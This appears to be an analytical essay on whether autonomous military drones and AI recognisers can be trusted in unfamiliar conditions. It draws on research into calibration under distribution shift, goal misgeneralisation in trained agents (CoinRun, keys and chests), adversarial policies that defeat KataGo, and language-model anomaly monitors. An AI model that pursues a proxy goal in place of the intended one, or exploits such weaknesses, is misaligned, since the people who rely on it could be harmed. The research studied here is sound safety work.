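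Ordinary testing doesn't catch shortcuts. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for the test, and that part contains the same shortcuts as the rest. Suppose most of the training photographs of armoured vehicles show a column on an open road, while most of the buses are in towns. The recogniser could learn to identify armour by the column and the road. It would pass its test, and then label a convoy of refugee buses on an open road as armour. Its confidence might well be high, because the convoy would have all the features it relies on.

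More data may help less than hoped. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that even very large datasets contained systematic biases, though datasets have grown since. They also point out that animals take shortcuts. Some laboratory rats seemed to navigate a maze by telling colours apart, until the researchers realised that the rats were smelling the paint. People also rely on context and recognise things faster in their usual surroundings, but they recognise things much better than networks do when that context is missing.

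### Calibration when conditions change

A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right. Good calibration would make the commander's confidence threshold work even with a mediocre recogniser, because confidence would fall when accuracy fell.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether models stay calibrated under distribution shift. They took networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion increased, with every method they tested.

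To measure calibration, they sorted the predictions into groups by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. These are the results across all the distorted pictures, in percentage points:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median gap | CIFAR-10, worst quarter starts at | ImageNet, median gap | ImageNet, worst quarter starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
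| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling divides all of a recogniser's scores by one number, chosen so that its confidence matches its accuracy on familiar data. It works well on such data and under mild distortion, but gets worse as the distortion increases. An army that calibrates its recogniser on photographs from its own training area therefore learns little about how far to trust the recogniser's confidence at the front.

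An ensemble averages the answers of several networks that were trained separately. Their answers tend to differ on unusual pictures, which lowers the average confidence. Most of the benefit came with five networks, but running five takes about five times as much computing power, which a small drone may not have. A swarm could instead carry different networks on different drones and compare their answers, if the drones can still communicate. This would also reduce the risk of a hundred drones making the same mistake, though networks trained on the same photographs may rely on the same shortcuts.

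The ensemble's results count against the claim that machines give no warning at all. On ImageNet, its typical gap was about three points even with distorted pictures, but those pictures still showed things from the classes it was trained on. When Ovadia and colleagues gave networks trained on handwritten digits a completely different set of pictures, most methods were confidently wrong. In a test on DNA from known and unknown bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

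These networks are now seven years old, but the table still shows how calibration can break down and that some methods hold up much better than others. A commander can't know whether a present-day recogniser has the same gaps, or any, until someone repeats the measurement on it in conditions like those she expects.

### The missile classifier

The best military example of this pattern is an experimental Air Force program for recognising missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program was trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the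 time", although its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%.

If both figures are right, the program should have made 10 mistakes per 100 labels but made about 75. That gap of 65 points is more than twice the level where the worst quarter of results begins for the ordinary network on CIFAR-10. A confidence threshold below 90% would probably have let most of those mistakes through.

The case rests on the remarks of one official. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed the story in a December news digest. Simpson gave a rough estimate and no test data, so outsiders can't check how many images the program processed or how it calculated its 90% figure. The Air Force also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, and any of these changes could have caused the drop.

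Simpson blamed the training data the Air Force had used, not the algorithm, which suggests that the right data might fix the problem. Collecting that data is easier for a car company, which can photograph pedestrians from every angle, than for an air force that wants pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles. Developers can generate artificial pictures from real ones, but someone still has to think of the necessary angles in advance.

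### The Marines in the cardboard box

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a similar problem with a detector it built under its Squad X programme to warn a squad of approaching people. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the detector to provide training data. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to touch it without being spotted, and all eight succeeded.

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes Marines getting past a detector that had learned what a walking person looks like. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The detector missed them because none of them looked like a person walking, but a human sentry would probably have been suspicious of a moving box.

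This story also comes from one official, Phil Root of DARPA, who told it to Paul Scharre for his book *Four Battlegrounds*. Scharre told the magazine in January 2023 that the result did not indicate what AI could do by then. Six days of footage of one squad was also very little to learn from. With more training data, the system might well have detected the somersaulting Marines, who would then have tried another way to evade it.

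The case is weaker evidence of overconfidence than people sometimes assume, because Root described eight missed detections but gave no confidence figure to compare with them.

### Maven in the snow

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone footage, and its software now helps American forces choose targets. According to Bloomberg, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. In snow, Maven's figure fell to about 30%. Without a figure for soldiers in snow, it is unclear whether Maven lost more accuracy than they did.

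*Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, reports a similar drop. Models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The drop would make sense if the models had partly learned the background, though people may also be harder to see against jungle. In Ukraine, the algorithms also had trouble with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

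Much of the public evidence on Maven's accuracy comes from Manson. She reports for Bloomberg, so the snow figures may share sources with her book, and interviews such as the one GZERO Media (2026) summarises repeat her findings without adding to them. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that she conducted hundreds of interviews, and her account deserves to be taken seriously. But her figures are hard to check because the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

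Maven's accuracy recovered, at least in part. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that early in the war in Ukraine the AI was not adapted to the country, snow or tanks, so American staff collected more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. The training examples came from the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Kraus writes that by May 2022 the Americans were frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, and that they sent 267 on their busiest day.

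Maven was brittle in Ukraine, but people soon noticed its failure because they were checking its output, and they could call the manufacturer. The drones at the bridge would have no one to check their output or make that call. Even in its early days, when more than half of its detections were wrong, Maven once spotted a person hiding in the bushes during a raid whom every human screener had missed. A tool with that record can be very useful when an analyst checks each detection, but it can be very dangerous on a weapon that acts on all of them.

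### Recognition on the weapon itself

Manson told Bateman in March 2026 that the more recent effort to put target recognition on American drones "has not been successful". Developers had adapted Maven's algorithms, which looked for things like tanks in satellite images, using a large amount of data on Chinese ships. In a demonstration, the adapted algorithms only sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer.

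Poor perception was only one reason for the programme's troubles. Manson also mentions late deliveries, infighting, and the difficulty of fitting the software to many types of drone, so the troubles are not a measure of how well the algorithms perceive. Some people in the Pentagon would apparently accept weak recognition at sea, where they could declare an area hostile and give civilian ships time to leave. The drone would then only need to detect that something was there. They could not justify weak recognition this way at a bridge on a refugee route.

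Ukrainian manufacturers are less pessimistic but also draw limits. Air Force Times quotes one of them, Matviyuk, as saying that autonomous targeting is effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". This is a seller's judgement, not a measurement. But although he has every reason to praise the technology, his claim doesn't cover the case that matters most at the bridge, where the enemy has hidden the tanks under trees.

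### Rear-end collisions in San Francisco

Armies don't like to share their systems' failures, so Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, turns to self-driving cars, whose operators have to report crashes to the American road safety regulator. She sorts crashes from San Francisco in 2023 into four groups: possible false detections (50%), unexpected actions by other road users (33%), missed detections (10%) and planning mistakes (7%). According to her, designers had not anticipated the first two types, which together make up 83% of the crashes.

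In the largest group of crashes, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind. Cummings attributes these crashes to the car braking hard for an obstacle that didn't exist. She notes that only about 30% of human drivers' crashes are of this type and finds the difference worrying.

A rear-end collision shows that a car slowed down more than the driver behind expected, but not that the road ahead was empty. The car may have braked for a real cyclist whom the other driver couldn't see, or stopped at a yellow light that most people would have driven through. Cummings includes the word "possible" in her label for the group, but in the text she treats these crashes as hallucinations.

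Comparing percentages is also misleading. In an invented example, human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance, and in 30 of them another vehicle hits them from behind. Self-driving cars are also hit from behind 30 times over the same distance, but they have only 30 other crashes instead of 70. Rear-end collisions then make up 50% of their crashes, although they are hit from behind no more often than human drivers. San Francisco's stop-and-go traffic may raise the share further.

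False detections do happen. The regulator opened an investigation into Teslas that brake for no apparent reason, and Cummings cites some evidence that shadows can cause the problem. Some of the collisions in San Francisco probably involved false detections. To find out how many, investigators would have to compare each car's record of what it detected with video of what was there.

### The Cruise crash

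Cummings's best example of an unexpected action is a crash on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street at night and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked, but still hit her, and she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She spent almost a year in hospital.

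The car had no sensors that could detect a person underneath it, but its camera had just picked up a pedestrian, and its accelerometers registered a collision immediately afterwards. A human driver would almost certainly have connected these two facts and kept the car still. Cummings adds that the car had predicted the collision at least seven seconds earlier but sped up.

She attributes this to computer vision, which she says doesn't "know" anything and has no memory. That seems too sweeping, because a car that predicts a collision seven seconds ahead must keep some track of what is moving around it. Engineers could also write a rule that a car must not move after hitting a pedestrian until someone has checked. But they would have to think of the rule first, which is the same difficulty that rule-based systems have.

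The crash was therefore only partly a failure of perception. The car lost sight of the woman, but it also did not use what it had already detected. A drone could fail in the same way if it recognised refugees on the bridge, lost them in smoke, and then carried on as if the bridge were empty.

### How much warning there is

The critics' third premise was that a machine does not detect its drop in performance and carries on as before. The evidence that accuracy falls is much better than the evidence that the machine's confidence is unwarranted. Accuracy fell in the laboratory tests, in the missile classifier and in Maven. The direct evidence of unwarranted confidence comes from the laboratory tests and from Simpson, whose account is the only one of a military system here that includes a confidence figure.

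Even in the laboratory, confidence usually fell somewhat, which a drone could have used as a warning. Engineers have built detectors that try to make more of this signal. But a weak signal can leave the commander worse off than she realises. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that her drones label 100 vehicles as tanks in summer. Of these labels, 95 pass her 90% confidence threshold, and two of the 95 are wrong. In snow, the drones again label 100 vehicles as tanks, but only 50 labels pass, and 20 of those are wrong. The threshold stops half of the attacks, but the share of mistaken attacks among the rest still rises from about 2% to 40%.

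A confidence threshold can't help when the detector misses something completely. A detector normally reports only what it finds, so if it misses the refugees, there is no low confidence score to make the drones hold fire. An operator watching the output would see the same thing whether the bridge was empty or full of refugees it had missed.

If the drones may attack only when they detect tanks approaching, failing to detect a tank does less harm because they then hold fire. But that order doesn't protect the refugees if the recogniser labels their buses as tanks with 97% confidence.

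## When a trained agent keeps its skill but pursues the wrong aim

A drone that recognised every bus and tank correctly could still destroy the bridge when it shouldn't, because it also has to choose what to do. Engineers often train a program to make such choices by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward that depends on the result. Over millions of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the program to make it more likely to choose actions that led to higher rewards.

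A program trained this way, called an agent, can lose its skill in new conditions and, for example, fly into a tree. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent but pursues something that merely coincided with the intended goal during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this may be more dangerous than the accidents an incompetent agent can cause, because a competent agent can use its skill to reach a bad outcome.

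### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. They trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was the only source of reward and always stood at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they tested the agents on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin.

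In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. That was only slightly better than a crude program that just moved or jumped to the right, which collected it in 55.50% because the coin was often in its way. Armstrong and his co-authors think the agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

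Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to find out what the agent was pursuing. The agent ran on through it in all 114 cases, so it had apparently learned to move right, not to reach the wall. They also found that the part of the program that estimates future reward gave high estimates at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

### Rewarding the means

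Suppose engineers train the bridge drones in a simulator where the column is always still on the far side when the drones arrive, so destroying the bridge always stops it. If they reward the drones for destroyed bridges, the drones learn what the reward asked for, and the reward was wrong. Rewarding them for stopping the column would not help, because in these missions both rewards give the same score. The drones would have no reason to learn the purpose of the strike. Strictly speaking, only the second case is goal misgeneralisation, but in both the drones could skilfully bomb the bridge after the column had crossed. (A safety monitor such as the one in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which kept a modified F-16 within its safety limits, would not object to a well-flown attack on the wrong occasion.)

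In another game, Langosco and colleagues saw an agent treat a means as an end. The agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half were useless.

A few exceptions in training may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the column has already crossed in 50 of 10,000 simulated missions. If the drones score one point for a correct decision and none for a wrong one, an agent that always bombs the bridge scores 99.5% of the maximum. Engineers who stop training once the score passes 99% may end up with this agent. If the column has already crossed in half of the real missions, the agent would be right only half the time.

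Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). An agent that pursues the wrong goal can pass training if the share of training situations that separate the two goals is no larger than the shortfall in score that training tolerates. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a related result for training environments that are ambiguous between goals.

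### Wider training

Varying the training works well in simple games. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. The bridge drones might likewise need only a modest number of training missions in which the column has already crossed.

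The share of training levels that must distinguish the right goal from the wrong one depends on the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three maze games, including one where a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary random training, agents in two of the games pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third game, about 1% was enough.

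They also tested a method that finds informative levels by measuring regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's own. A drone that always bombs has no regret when the column is still on the far side, but high regret when the column has crossed. Training therefore concentrates on missions where the column has crossed, even if they are rare. In the cheese game, the method worked when only 1% of the available levels separated the goals, and some versions worked with fewer.

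The strongest version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. But it used the best possible score for each level, which a path-finding algorithm had calculated. Nobody has such an algorithm for a battle. When the method had to estimate the best score in the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary random training.

The method also needs a simulator that can produce the informative situations and a reward that scores them correctly. For the bridge order, the engineers would have to decide which action to reward when the column has crossed but its fuel trucks haven't, since the higher commander might still want the bridge destroyed.

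Even so, this is an improvement on writing rules. The engineers don't have to list every exception if they can build a simulated war in which columns move by themselves and reward the drones for their effect on the column. Situations the engineers hadn't thought of could arise during training, although the frozen river would still be missing unless the simulator could freeze rivers.

### Stating the goal

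A commander might hope to avoid the problem by stating the purpose outright, as she would to a lieutenant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention earlier work on giving agents a description of their task in ordinary language. But if every training mission came with the sentence "destroy the bridge to stop the column", an agent could ignore the second half and lose nothing. The words would affect its behaviour only if different purposes had called for different actions in training, for instance if some orders were meant to stop a column and others to cut off its supplies. An explicit goal therefore depends on varied training too. (Agents built on language models are a different case, because they have already learned a great deal about what words mean.)

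Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked for a company called Aligned AI, used a method that generated two candidate goals for CoinRun, going right and getting the coin. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures. The agent then collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued both goals without asking anyone. The result is hard to check because the method is proprietary. The method also relied on exploring 50 of the new levels and then training further in the new conditions, though without reward information from them, which drones that have just arrived at the bridge can't do.

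Asking the commander may still be useful before launch. An engineer could show her two simulated outcomes, one with the bridge down and the column already across, the other with the bridge intact and the column stopped, and use her choice to decide which result to reward. Someone would first have to realise that destroying the bridge and stopping the column could happen separately.

Another approach is to check the targets an agent sets for itself. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an estimator that can reject bad targets, and argues that this reduces goal misgeneralisation. The estimator mainly checks whether the agent can reach a target, so it would probably not save the bridge, which is just as easy to hit after the column has crossed.

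### Trained drones and fighters

The games above are much simpler than combat, but trained agents can also excel at tasks closer to it. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, an agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 in simulated dogfights, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021).

Recent results in unfamiliar conditions are mixed. In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) trained an agent for long-range air combat using only the F-16. They then tested it on four other aircraft without retraining it, using flight controllers adapted to each one. The agent won an average of 45.5% of its simulated fights, which is far from collapse but still too low to satisfy pilots.

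Unfamiliar opponents can cause worse trouble. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones trained to chase other drones. When the target flew erratically or hovered, the interceptors sometimes responded badly or crashed. A hovering target behaved unlike the opponents the interceptors had practised against, even though it ought to be easier to catch.

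*ASGARD* (2026) compares two controllers on drones whose steering commands an attacker has tampered with. Both controllers trained only on attacks that affected pitch, the up-and-down tilt of the nose, and then faced attacks on other controls. The researchers' own controller completed 77% of its missions and crashed in 7%, while the other completed 49% and crashed in 35%. Controllers with the same narrow training can therefore differ in how well they handle unfamiliar attacks.

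In most of these cases the agents lost skill, and none is a clear example of goal misgeneralisation. The closest is probably the "habitual grouping" of a drone swarm in *RALLY* (2025). When the researchers added more drones than the swarm had trained with, it kept forming the groups it had learned and left other targets uncovered. A low score alone can't show whether an agent has lost its skill or kept it and pursued the wrong goal. In CoinRun, researchers could tell because they moved the coin and watched where the agent went.

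Researchers are trying to train such agents in a wider range of conditions. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) trains against a changing pool of opponents, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) uses one policy for teams of different sizes, including teams that lose drones on the way. But *Flying by Inference* (2026) calls performance on missions unlike those in training an open challenge.

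### An opponent who searches for weak spots

In the examples so far, the unfamiliar conditions arose by chance or because a researcher chose them. An enemy can look for them, and the best evidence of how well this works comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself.

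An adversarial program won 97.3% of 1,000 games of Go against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet it loses to human amateurs. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The failure is silent, and it occurs in choosing an action rather than in recognising an image. KataGo badly misjudges the position but is still playing to win, so this isn't goal misgeneralisation.

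More search per move helped KataGo only somewhat. Even with 10 million search steps per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 36 of 50 games. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the winning strategy from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions like those in the attack. The original attacker soon won almost nothing, but with further training it won 47% of its games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers:

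| Defence | Defender's search steps per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
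| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker almost stopped winning when the defender searched further, and *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own account of the work, reports a similar drop in another attack's win rate, from 65% to 27%. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack took little compute. But each new attacker they trained learned to win, usually with a variant of the same ring. Those variants look much alike to people, who can easily avoid them all. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer says that two of the supposedly different attacks are still attacks on rings.

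These results strengthen the critics' case. A machine that does worse than people only in unfamiliar conditions may still be safer overall if those conditions are rare, but an enemy who knows which conditions make it fail can create them often.

Wang and colleagues had advantages that an enemy might lack, though. They could play against a copy of KataGo as often as they liked. Their attacking program won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other Go programs it had never trained against. An enemy would need to capture a drone and get its software running, or learn from watching many attacks. A Go player can also put a stone on almost any empty point, whereas moving a tank column into a confusing formation takes time and may expose it to other weapons.

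The drones' makers can run the same search before the enemy does. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a fast method for finding settings in which trained agents fail, without training an attacker. If the enemy finds a trick the makers missed, the makers could probably retrain the drones against it fairly easily after the first bad strike, but the drones already on their way to the bridge, with their radios jammed, would still be fooled by it.

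## Whether general-purpose models supply the missing common sense

Anyone who has read a few war stories knows that tanks tear up soft ground and that armies blow up bridges to stop someone from crossing them. None of the drones described so far had this background knowledge. A large language model picks up much of it by learning to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and a vision-language model also learns from pictures. The newest reply to the critics is that a vision-language model could read the bridge order, compare its purpose with what the cameras show, and work out that the purpose no longer applies.

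### How a language model watches a robot

In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) built a monitor of this kind for a simulated self-driving car. They started from two real incidents in which Teslas reacted to unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck and to pictures of stop signs on billboards. The camera software arguably made no mistake about the traffic lights, which were real, but lights carried on a truck don't direct traffic. An empty road in the middle of an offensive is odd in a similar way, since every part of the picture is familiar.

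Twice a second, an object detector turns the car's camera image into a list of phrases, such as "a traffic light on a truck". A program inserts the list into a prewritten prompt that describes the language model as the car's fault monitor. The model answers four questions about each object: whether it is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The model then labels the whole scene normal or abnormal. The prompt includes a worked example in which a pedestrian's bright green balloon counts as an anomaly because the car might mistake it for a green light.

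In the bridge example, an engineer could put the order and its purpose into the prompt and ask whether anything in view means that destroying the bridge would no longer stop the column. Nobody would have to write a rule about churned-up ground or solve the hard part of the frame problem, which was deciding in advance which facts matter. But the model can use the churned-up ground only if the object detector puts it on the list.

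### Familiar things in odd places

In the driving simulator, the monitor caught 92% of 50 anomalies, which included stop signs on billboards and an elephant in the next lane. Two statistical novelty detectors caught 48% and 30%. The monitor raised false alarms on 22% of ordinary observations.

The scoring favored the monitor because Elhafsi and colleagues counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor raised the alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view, but counted false alarms observation by observation. If an anomaly stayed in view for five seconds, or ten observations, a monitor that went off at random on 22% of observations would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.78^10, which is also about 92%. The real monitor was probably doing more than guessing, though, because one of the statistical detectors had almost the same false alarm rate (21%) and caught only about half as many anomalies.

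A false alarm rate of 22% would still make the monitor useless at the bridge. It would raise more than 500 false alarms over a twenty-minute window, and drones that held fire each time would hardly ever attack.

Most of the errors came from the object detector. When the researchers replaced its lists of objects with accurate ones from the simulator, the monitor caught every anomaly and the false alarm rate fell to 8%. But the language model also made some errors itself. It classified one stop sign on a billboard as normal on the grounds that a self-driving car should be able to obey stop signs. It gave the opposite answer when the researchers changed the order of the objects on the list, which wouldn't change a human officer's judgment.

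The monitor also missed most mistakes in perception, flagging only 9% of the object detector's errors in ordinary scenes. If a drone's camera software described the refugees' buses as armoured carriers, the model would therefore probably accept the description. It might then reason soundly from that false description and conclude that the column was now on the bridge and that this was the moment to strike.

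In a second experiment, Elhafsi and colleagues had a robot arm put coloured blocks into bowls. They added objects that a person would expect to confuse it, such as a spatula with a square purple head next to purple blocks. The language model flagged 86% of these objects, so its judgments mostly matched people's. But its alarms didn't predict whether the robot would fail. The model raised an alarm in 113 of the 136 attempts that failed (83%) and in 103 of the 114 that succeeded (90%). The arm often failed for reasons nobody could explain, even with no extra object on the table. Common sense about the world doesn't include knowledge of a particular machine's weaknesses, which someone has to supply separately.

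Neither experiment gave the model an order and asked whether the order's purpose still held. Both used a language model from 2022, so a current one might well do much better on the same scenes.

### Nineteen seconds to think

A drone in flight also needs the answer in time, so Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) split the monitor into a fast part and a slow part in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*.

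The fast part uses a small language model to turn each scene description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It compares the new list with stored ones from normal operation and raises an alarm if none is close enough. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of the normal records would trigger an alarm. After an alarm, a larger language model considers the scene and either lets the drone continue or chooses a fallback, such as landing somewhere else. Meanwhile, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach every fallback, which usually means slowing down.

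They measured the delays on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a drone. The two larger models ran in a data centre, and the drone's computer queried them over a network:

| Model | Job | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet | Fast check, on board | 0.028 seconds |
| Mistral | Fast check, on board | 0.32 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | Reasoning, over the network | 3.1 seconds |
| GPT-4 | Reasoning, over the network | 18.9 seconds |

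A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers nearly 380 metres while it waits for GPT-4.

On simulated driving scenes with accurate lists of objects, the Mistral version of the fast check caught 95% of anomalies with a 5% false alarm rate. GPT-4 without stored records caught 74% with a 19% false alarm rate. MPNet, a much smaller model than Mistral, caught 69%. So a smaller model with a good record of what is normal can beat a larger one that has only general knowledge.

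At least some versions need records from the place where they are used. One that compared camera images directly, instead of descriptions, had a false alarm rate of 5% when its records included ordinary scenes from the same routes, but 57% when they came only from other routes. Drones on their way to a bridge behind enemy lines are unlikely to have records of normal flights there. Sinha and colleagues report that the version based on descriptions was not affected by such differences in appearance.

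In 500 simulated flights, the drone always reached the landing area that the slow model chose. With a planner that ignored the model's delay, it did so only 23% of the time. These flights tested whether the drone could carry out the model's choice, not whether the choice was right. In a separate written test about an air taxi, GPT-4 chose correctly between continuing and falling back for 90% of anomalies. The simulated flights allowed only 1.5 seconds for an answer, far less than GPT-4 took on the real hardware.

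Jamming makes the problem worse, because a drone that has lost its link can't query a data centre and has to rely on the models it carries. Llama 2, a model with seven billion adjustable values that a drone's computer could plausibly run, got 52% on the air taxi test, about what random guessing would get. Small models have improved since 2024, so that figure is probably out of date, but limited computing power remains a problem. David Ware of the consulting firm McKinsey said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that a lack of hardware is an issue for some uses of AI at the front line.

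### Games without instructions

The strongest recent evidence for general-purpose models comes from a set of computer games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes them as a test of how well a player copes with an environment unlike any it has met. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with a handful of keys and sometimes a pointer. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the keys do, what counts as winning, and how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of the human world would help little.

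People can solve all the games in the ARC-AGI-3 test. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

That score compares the number of moves the AI needs on each level with the number people need, rather than measuring the percentage of games solved. A player therefore loses points for unnecessary moves as well as for getting stuck. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, which excludes everyone who gave up.

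Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember. Under the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects. With a harness that also preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long histories, Astra scored 99.9% and, in one setting, needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar improvement for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved all six levels of one game with OpenAI's own harness, while no leading model got past the first level with the official one. A drone's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation may therefore depend as much on how its engineers handle memory as on which model they install.

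The results count against the claim that machines can't cope with anything they haven't practised. Astra worked out the rules of new games, wrote them down in a shorthand it had made up, and used them to plan. In another setup, where it could write and run programs, it wrote one for a maze game that compared its predictions with what happened. Similarly, people often notice that a plan has gone wrong when something they expected doesn't happen. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than machines even after machines learned to solve the games, but that prediction proved wrong within six months.

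Combat differs from these games in several ways that matter for the bridge order. The games don't advance until the model makes a move. The player can learn by trying things, often with an undo key, but nobody can destroy a bridge just to find out whether the defenders needed it. The rules of a game stay the same, and no enemy is trying to mislead the player, so success in these games doesn't show that a model could withstand the kind of attacks that beat the Go programs. The pictures are also clean grids, with no smoke or snow. ARC Prize itself notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

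The games also test almost the opposite of what the bridge order requires. In the games, the player has to find each level's goal, while the drones at the bridge have to work out whether the goal their commander has already stated still makes sense. A player that never gives up would do well at the games, but at the bridge it would keep pursuing the goal even after it stopped making sense.

Some of the rise may also come from practice on similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' colour code correctly although the code was not in the prompt. The new test's private games are meant to guard against this, but a developer could still train a model on many games of the same type, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

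Astra, the model that adapts best to new conditions, is also too large for the bridge drones to rely on. OpenAI offers it through its own services and through cloud companies, which a jammed drone can't reach, and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

### Are the doubts out of date?

In her 2026 paper on self-driving cars, Cummings calls generative AI, which includes language models, "highly unsuitable for weapons systems". She argues that it can't reliably reason about space, do mathematics, apply common sense to the physical world, or check whether it has done a task correctly.

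Her figure for spatial reasoning is at best 53%, and she names GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, nearly three years before she published in February 2026. Her sweeping claim about mathematics looks even weaker, since OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in the subject. Astra's games required a good deal of spatial planning, and its maze program did a form of self-checking. This doesn't show that current models understand the physical world well, but her evidence no longer supports the claim that they can't do these things at all.

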